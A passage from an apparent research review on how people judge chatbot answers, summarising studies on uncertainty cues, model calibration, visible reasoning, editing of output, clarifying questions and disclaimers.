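| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, or how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. The shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI, but the coloured highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment lowered trust, so colouring doesn't have a consistent effect.

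The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word, which is only loosely related to whether a statement is true. A word may have a low probability because the model could also have written "illness" instead of "disease", and a false claim may consist entirely of highly probable words. Some readers may have taken unshaded text as confirmed, which would explain why they accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

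The diagram made people check answers less often. In the logs, people opened links on about 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without any uncertainty information. They searched the web on 25% of questions with the diagram and 34% without. The paper reports different rates in its separate analysis of right and wrong answers, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

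Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But people who saw the diagram were no more accurate than those who didn't, took about as long, and were less confident in their own answers. The diagram's evidence also came from the same model as the answer, and the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model was confidently wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hedges seem to have led people to consult outside evidence.

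The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in their design and their method of estimating uncertainty. For example, a diagram of arguments might reduce checking even without any scores.

Long answers may contain more doubtful claims than readers have time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to think aloud while reading long answers. Some found it hard to say whether they were unsure about a passage, and very specific details often made them suspicious. The researchers then built a system that picks out doubtful items, ranks them, and shows the reader some context and a choice of next steps for each.

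In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, the system made checking more efficient than an ordinary confidence cue did. Mei and colleagues conclude that seeing uncertainty isn't the same as managing it. This fits the results for the bar and the shaded words, because both cues showed people that something was doubtful but not how to check it.

### Can models give honest cues?

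In 2023, chatbots seldom hedged. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude and LLaMA 2, multiple-choice questions without asking about confidence. Only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When asked to express their confidence, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that sounded certain were wrong. Of the hedged answers, 68% were wrong, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy, but readers would have expected far fewer mistakes in the answers that sounded certain.

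Training may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues examined the human preference data that developers use to train models, and found that people chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. In their tests, a model that predicts such preferences gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it.

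Telling newer models to hedge when they are unsure can help a lot. Tao and colleagues asked models hard factual questions and gave each answer a confidence score based on how people had rated similar wording.

| Model | AUC, question only | AUC, told to hedge | ECE, question only | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
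| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5's wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The instruction barely improved GPT-5's wording but improved Claude Sonnet 4's a great deal. Most people don't add such an instruction to their questions, but a developer could include it in the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

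Developers can also train models to hedge. Tao and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied. They then trained the model on sentences that expressed a matching degree of doubt. The AUC of its ordinary answers rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on a harder set.

Calibration has improved in some newer models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 scored 0.067 at its standard setting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, scored 0.344, and a human tester had the lowest error.

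A model can give calibrated percentages and still express uncertainty in words differently from people. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express uncertainty in words while answering science questions. For each phrase, they calculated the confidence value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
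| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| confident | 90% | 84% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

On these figures, about 18 of 50 answers marked "very likely" would be right, but readers would expect 43. GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than its "very likely". The values are estimates rather than counts, from a method that pulls the values of similarly worded phrases together, so the zero for "likely" doesn't mean every such answer was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

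When Duan and colleagues interpreted the models' phrases the way people do, the wording separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5). Its wording tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong, so a reader who followed the wording would have done worse than one who ignored it.

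A model could use words for uncertainty differently from people and still be informative if it used them consistently, because readers or software could learn what its phrases meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. They compared each phrase with the model's internal confidence, measured by how rarely its repeated answers to a question contradicted each other. This measure doesn't capture accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

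Predicting GPT-5's internal confidence from its average for each phrase on one set of questions gave an error of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points. But Gemini's internal confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase it used, so it was easy to predict and the choice of phrase conveyed little.

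Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and plain statements. When Liu and Cohan left out plain statements, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

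Developers could use values like Duan and colleagues' to replace a model's phrases with ones people would understand correctly. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that developers would need different replacements for different kinds of question, which is awkward in a chat, where the subject can change with every message.

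## Does showing the model's reasoning help people judge the answer?

Visible reasoning helps people judge an answer when the reasoning contains a mistake they can recognise, such as a contradiction. When the model makes a claim they don't know is false, or leaves out something important, the reasoning often only makes them more willing to accept the answer.

### What chat products show

Many chatbots now run on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it makes the answers more accurate. Users rarely see the whole text. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive from Claude models is always a summary, and that some settings omit it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open models, advises against showing users the raw text, which may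 contain harmful material or repeat the developer's private instructions. In ChatGPT, a separate summarizer model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. Depending on the product, a user may see a summary of steps, a panel of "thinking" text, or only an animation during a pause.

### Why an explanation may not match the process

A chatbot can also write an explanation after it has chosen an answer, but that explanation is meant for the reader and may not describe how the model reached the answer. A chain of thought is more likely to be part of that process, because the model writes it first and uses it as input when writing the answer. But the model may not use each sentence the way a reader would expect, and if the interface shows a summary, another model has selected what to include.

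In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

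In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably expect this sentence to depend on an earlier one that gives the same distance. Deleting the earlier sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the question, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what the model wrote.

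This is a good reason not to read a chain of thought as an account of how the model works, but a weaker reason not to use it to check answers, since someone could fail this test and still notice that James's total was wrong.

People may find an explanation written afterwards more informative about the model's process than the chain of thought itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants whether what they read helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's raw chains of thought and for 83.0% of the explanations that a different model had written afterwards to support R1's answers.

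### How people read a pause

A pause can suggest that a chatbot is thinking even when it shows no reasoning. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a GPT-4o chatbot that began its replies after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 (5.76). They also rated replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The researchers had set the delays, so a longer wait did not indicate a better reply.

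The delay did not significantly change how much people trusted the information. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), however, most participants said they would use the system that responded fastest.

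"Thinking" text can change what people believe a chatbot is doing during the pause before it answers. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. One group got a suggestion with no visible thinking. The other two first saw a panel of text for five seconds, which promised one group empathy and emotional support and the other expert guidance and reliable knowledge. The chatbot followed the same instructions for writing the suggestion in all three groups.

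People who saw the supportive text rated the chatbot as warmer than those who saw no text (4.71 versus 4.01 out of 7). The expert text raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. In written comments, people who saw the supportive text often said the chatbot was considering their situation, while those who saw the expert text said it was processing the problem to find a good answer. Some called the expert version competent, but competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

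Cox and colleagues had GPT-4o write the panel's text from a separate instruction to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, and it contained no reasoning about the person's problem. The expert text therefore raised trust without giving people any evidence that the advice was good. Some people were disappointed when the short suggestion didn't live up to the text. The study can't separate the effect of the text from that of the pause, because none of its three groups had a silent five-second pause without the text.

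### When the reasoning is wrong but the answer is right

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested displays of real reasoning steps in a fact-checking task. Sixty-eight people each entered six factual questions and read a chatbot's answers and reasoning. The reasoning appeared with the answer for one group, after a short delay for another, and only after pressing a button for the third. Each person saw correct reasoning three times and incorrect reasoning three times. Each kind appeared once with a sentence expressing certainty, once with one expressing doubt, and once with neither.

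| | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 4.09 | 5.77 | 94% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 3.81 | 5.47 | 86% |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 4.14 | 5.96 | 96% |
| No such sentence | 3.97 | 5.59 | 91% |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 3.75 | 5.31 | 84% |

Correct reasoning and expressions of certainty raised trust, confidence and acceptance. The timing of the reasoning had no significant effect, but each group had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

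The lower acceptance of answers with incorrect reasoning probably doesn't reflect good judgment. In the published example, the chatbot correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast. The incorrect reasoning places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and still reaches the right conclusion. If the other questions followed this pattern, the flawed reasoning raised under-reliance from 6% to 14%, and the study can't show whether reasoning helps people catch wrong answers.

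The study also had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so Sun and colleagues didn't test their claim that incorrect reasoning lowered trust more than showing none.

Participants said they used the reasoning mainly to check the chatbot's logic and decide how far to trust it. They looked for missing considerations and steps that didn't fit the answer. Many wanted separate steps, signs of uncertainty, visible self-correction, or a summary they could expand. But some said the reasoning made them more confident about subjects they knew little about, where they were least able to check it.

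### Explanations or search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether explanations help people when the model is wrong. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection of claims that people had written to fool others. One group saw only the claim. Three others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, ten Wikipedia passages from a search system, or both. A fifth group saw the claim with GPT-3.5's arguments for and against it.

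People judged 59% of the claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 73% when they also had the passages, and 74% when they had the model's explanation instead. They took about 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. The explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. When an explanation was wrong, the people who read it did worse than those who saw only the claim.

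| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Seeing arguments for both sides of a claim reduced people's over-reliance on wrong explanations, but it also reduced the benefit of right ones. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than with a single explanation when GPT-3.5 had got the claim wrong, and 14 points lower when it had got the claim right. On these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Each group had only 16 people, so the 60% threshold is rough.

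Palod and colleagues also tested arguments for both sides, using hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
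| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the raw chain of thought improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as seeing arguments for both sides did. It raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The summary, which is closer to what most chat products show, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments for both sides helped. With 25 people in each group, even the larger differences may be partly chance.

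On these figures, arguments for both sides would give higher accuracy than an explanation in favour of the AI's answer, but only if the AI were right less than about 64% of the time. This is close to the threshold from Si and colleagues' experiment.

### Mistakes that readers can and can't spot

Participants in Si and colleagues' study who overcame a wrong explanation most often said they did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Readers can catch this mistake without knowing who Hughes was. Self-contradictory explanations also made people more sceptical in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

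Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranked fifth. In its argument for the claim, GPT-3.5 repeated both numbers and concluded that the claim was true. The argument has no gap or contradiction, so a reader who doesn't follow baseball can't find the error. The argument against the claim gave the correct ranking, but readers then had to guess which argument to believe, and some chose the wrong one.

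Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice different kinds of error. They gave each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
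| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

The high figure for invented details probably wouldn't carry over to most chats. Participants had the picture and description in front of them, so they could see that a detail didn't belong. Someone reading about Joe Torre has nothing to compare the ranking with. The researchers also asked participants directly about errors, which people reading a chatbot's reply may not think to look for.

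Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and they were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models. People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99. Participants reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident (40.5%) than when it sounded hesitant (50.4%). These figures appear to include reports of errors in sound reasoning, so a confident tone may have led people to report fewer false errors as well as miss real ones.

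An AI's reasoning can persuade people even when they know what it leaves out. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people used an AI's advice to decide whether to hire fictional candidates. In the second half, they also saw a score for each candidate's personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. Participants still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (about 81% to 82%) than when they didn't (77.3%). Short and long versions of the reasoning had almost the same effect, although in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, greater length raised confidence.

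The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without visible reasoning, 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. But reasoning had already improved accuracy slightly in the first half, which left less room for the extra score to help and may explain part of the difference.

Poor reasoning can usefully warn people that an answer may be wrong. In a study by Palod and colleagues, when participants found a raw chain of thought unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% of them correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. These are correlations, but most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious.

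This warning is useful only to the extent that bad reasoning predicts a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose relationship between the two in reasoning models. Someone who notices that the chatbot has put Miami in California in its reasoning has good reason to check the answer against a map, but would be wrong to reject it because of that error alone.

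## What changes when users can edit, refine and build on the output?

People are more willing to use a system's output when they can change it, and they feel more in control of the result. There is much less evidence that they get better at noticing errors. Users mostly fix problems they can see, such as the tone of a letter, and a false statement can remain after many rounds of edits.

### Four kinds of control

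Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler has a draft email that gives her landlord the wrong legal deadline for repairs. If she rephrased her request to get a friendlier version, the chatbot would probably keep the wrong deadline, and she might trust the chatbot more because it had done what she asked.

She could also ask for another answer, which many chat products let users do with a button. If the second draft gives a different deadline, at least one of the two is wrong. She learns less if the deadlines match, because a model can repeat a mistake. People may trust such agreement too much. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites the Theta experiment as evidence that people respond more to consistency than to correctness, though that experiment tested contradictions within one explanation, not between answers.

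A third option is to edit the text herself. Some chat products open a document beside the conversation, and some word processors have a built-in chatbot. Editing makes her read the email more closely. But she will mostly change the parts she knows about, and she may be less inclined to doubt the rest once the email feels like her own work.

The fourth kind of control is correction by other people. On Wikipedia, a reader who knows housing law can correct a wrong deadline for everyone who reads the page later. A reply in a private chat usually has only one reader, who asked because she didn't know the answer and so may not notice a mistake.

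### Why people trust Wikipedia and ChatGPT

In *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people what makes them trust each source, using five focus groups and one interview, with 14 participants in all (Elon University, *Chris Chen, co-researchers examine trust levels of ChatGPT-generated content*, 2024). Yongnam Jung explains in Penn State News' *Q&A* that participants trusted Wikipedia partly because anyone can edit an entry, so somebody will correct a mistake. They also liked being able to have a human conversation with ChatGPT, which increased their trust in it.

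Open editing is a better reason for trust than conversation because it lets people remove errors, though a reader can't easily tell whether anyone knowledgeable has looked at a particular sentence. A conversation removes errors only if the user suspects one or the model happens to correct itself. S. Shyam Sundar, who worked on the study, told Penn State News that ChatGPT's answers seem specific to the user's question, but that users often don't realise how generic they are.

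Participants were still sceptical of ChatGPT's information, mainly because it lacked the references they found on Google and Wikipedia. Most of them came from higher education, where they had heard a lot about the failings of generative AI. Sundar called the study very small and preliminary. Many chatbots now add links to their answers, so this reason for scepticism has weakened. Yazan and colleagues' 2025 survey also found that the flow of interaction and the conversational interface were ChatGPT's most popular design features, but their popularity doesn't show that they make people believe the answers.

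### Forecasts that people could adjust

Forecasting experiments provide firmer evidence that people rely more on output they can change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid participants according to how well they predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. Participants had nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

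| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

Being able to change the forecasts by two percentiles was almost as attractive as being able to change them by ten, even though two percentiles make little difference when the average error is 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily much.

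People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts because more of them used it, and it forecast better than they did. They were not good at correcting it. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged, but they were more satisfied with their method.

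Having some control also improved people's opinion of the model. When participants chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Part of this difference may be because the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their judgment was.

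People are probably also more willing to use text when they can adjust it. In a further experiment, letting people make small adjustments raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so the effect isn't limited to statistical models. But chatbot users can nearly always edit what they get, so they rarely have to choose between a fixed answer and none. Text also has no equivalent of a two-percentile limit on adjustments, since changing one digit in a dose can matter more than rewriting the whole page.

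The effect on accuracy is much less likely to carry over to chatbots. In these experiments, following the model was the better strategy, so anything that made people rely on it more tended to improve their results. Whether following a chatbot is the better strategy depends on the question. Chatbot users also often have information the model lacks, such as the date the boiler broke down. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve forecasts when such missing information is important.

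### Writing with AI suggestions

The freedom to edit can make writers feel independent even while a system influences what they write. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused, the text editor suggested more text, which the researchers had slanted towards one side. The researchers then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking.

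The writers felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One had been comfortable accepting suggestions because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back", but noticed in the replay that they had drifted from a neutral position. The suggestions often interrupted writers before they had worked out what they wanted to say, so they decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of a point themselves. Some also took polished sentences as a sign of expertise.

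One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about subjects such as fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Editing gives little protection against this kind of influence. Each sentence may be true, so the writer finds nothing to correct and may not notice that benefits have been left out.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in an earlier experiment, including 462 without AI. The topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in people's essays, even when the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. Some of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written.

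The experiment that produced the logs gives stronger evidence of influence, because it compared assistants that took opposite sides. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about the same question. The assistant's position affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey about social media.

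Later experiments led by researchers at Cornell University covered issues such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, participants' views moved towards the assistant's position even if they used none of the text it suggested. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that suggestions made while participants wrote influenced them more than the same arguments shown as static text.

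These assistants completed people's sentences rather than conversing with them. The experiments were also about opinions, which have no agreed right answer, so they can't show how often people over-relied on the assistants.

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) studied a design closer to current chat products, with a GPT-4.1 chatbot in one panel and a text editor in another. The 302 participants had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay. Before each new message, they rated how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn and self-confidence fell by about 0.12.

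Participants differed widely around these averages. Trust stayed roughly stable for 77% of them and rose mainly among those who started with less trust and had more room to increase it. The 27% whose self-confidence fell by at least two points asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than those whose confidence stayed stable. People whose confidence fell and then recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence stayed down.

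Asking for feedback may preserve confidence because the writer still has to decide what to change. But people who were already struggling may have been more likely to hand over the editing. The trust ratings also can't show whether the chatbot deserved more trust by the end or whether people had become used to working with it.

### Refined answers and finished-looking products

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of careful use in 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model classified whether each of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts or giving examples, appeared in each conversation.

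Users refined the output in 85.7% of the conversations, building on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. In these conversations, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context as in conversations without refinement. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same differences as 14.7 and 17.1 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations with refinement and 3% of those without, and identified missing context in about 23% and 6%. Users therefore did not visibly question Claude's reasoning in most of the conversations where they refined its output.

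The 5.6-fold difference also arises partly because the behaviours overlap. A user who writes "That doesn't follow, try again" is both questioning the reasoning and refining the answer. Conversations with refinement may also be longer, which would give every other behaviour more chances to appear. Another explanation, suggested in the discussion guide, is that complex tasks may require both more refinement and more scrutiny. The correlation doesn't show that sending more messages makes people more critical, although Anthropic recommends follow-up questions as a way to use AI better.

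About 12.3% of the conversations produced an artifact, a finished-looking product such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations but were less likely to evaluate the result.

| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
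| Refining the output | +9.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 points |

Refining and questioning therefore don't always go together. In the published figures, users questioned the reasoning in about 13% of conversations with artifacts and 16% of those without, a modest drop of 3.1 percentage points. If refining and questioning were as closely linked here as in the whole sample, the extra refinement would have come with an increase of about 1.4 points.

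One explanation Anthropic offers is that people treat work as finished if it looks finished. Another is that factual precision may matter less for many artifacts. Someone designing an app menu has few facts to check, so less fact-checking would be reasonable.

People may also test artifacts outside the chat by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague. Running a program is often a better test than asking Claude to explain it, because the result doesn't depend on Claude's explanation. Users could therefore be evaluating artifacts more carefully than ordinary answers while appearing less careful in the chat records. The conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed also don't include checks made outside the chat.

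The fuller instructions could also partly explain why users identified missing context less often. If users state their goal and format and give examples at the start, Claude is less likely to miss them. This wouldn't explain why users also checked facts less often.

Comparing types of artifact would help separate these explanations. If the drop in scrutiny appears only for code, checks outside the chat are a likely cause. If it also appears for reports full of factual claims, the finished look becomes a more plausible cause. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same report, with the same planted errors, either as a chat message or as a formatted document in a side panel, and recording every check they make, including those in other programs.

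### When the chatbot asks the questions

A chatbot can also let users shape an answer before it writes one. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Each person saw three recommendations, one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its recommendation to the answers.

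For example, one task was to choose a smart lock and have it installed within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
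|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Discernment | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so discernment hardly changed. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the tailored answers suited people better. People asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases after the questions and 19% without them. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting a wrong answer, such as a lock that arrives a week late.

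People accepted the extra wrong answers mainly when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, which was close to the 39% in the group that got no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt a matter was settled once the chatbot had asked about it and followed their reply. People may also have stopped reading once they saw that the answer matched their preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the chatbot always followed the replies it received.

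General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. But 81% of the people who answered questions agreed at least slightly that being asked made them trust the final response more. They may have felt that this answer needed less checking without thinking better of the assistant overall, in which case a general trust rating would not show the change.

### Comfort or better judgment?

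Control over the output helps people most with mistakes they already know enough to recognise. In a pilot for the clarifying-questions experiment, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

This difference could make refinement misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft has six faults the user can see, such as a wrong tone or a missing request, and four false statements. After several rounds of changes, the user has removed five of the visible faults and one false statement. The draft is much better, with four faults instead of ten, but the user can see only one of them. Because most of the visible faults are gone, the draft seems nearly perfect, even though three false statements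 remain.

Control over the output improves users' judgment when it brings in new evidence. Someone who changes a program and runs it can see whether it works, at least on the cases they try. Someone who asks a chatbot for its source and opens it can compare the source with the answer. An editor who knows the subject can add knowledge that neither the user nor the chatbot had. Changing only the wording adds no evidence, although reading closely enough to edit might lead a user to question a claim.

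An experiment could test that last possibility by giving people the same draft, with false statements and departures from their instructions planted in it. One group would only read the draft, another would refine it through chat, and a third would edit it directly. Everyone would then mark the statements they doubted and say how confident they were in the rest. If editing improves judgment, the third group should doubt more of the false statements but no more of the true ones. If editing only makes people comfortable, that group should be more confident in the text but no better at finding the false statements.

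## Do warnings, disclosure and added effort reduce over-reliance?

Making people work a little before they accept an AI's answer usually reduces over-reliance, but it often makes them reject correct answers too. Warnings that are always shown rarely change how credible people find AI text, although one warning seems to have improved decisions on a reasoning test.

### Standing disclaimers

In January 2026, ChatGPT displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing and colleagues tested a somewhat more specific warning in a preregistered experiment, separate from the one on unfolding conversations. In October 2023, they showed 508 people in Germany a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A randomly chosen group also saw a note that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

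The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.114) or how credible they found the information (p = 0.152). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. People's general attitude towards chatbots mattered far more. Its effect size (Cohen's f) for trustworthiness was 0.55, compared with 0.07 for the note.

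Many participants may not have read the disclaimer, since 55% failed the attention check, but excluding those who failed didn't change the results. Everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so people who kept believing it made no mistake, and the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors.

*Always Check Important Information!* reports three further experiments with AI-generated scientific texts. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference to credibility ratings, but longer notes on either the AI's strengths or its limitations raised them, perhaps because disclosing faults makes a source seem honest. In Li and Aral's experiment, an introduction to how AI search works didn't change average trust.

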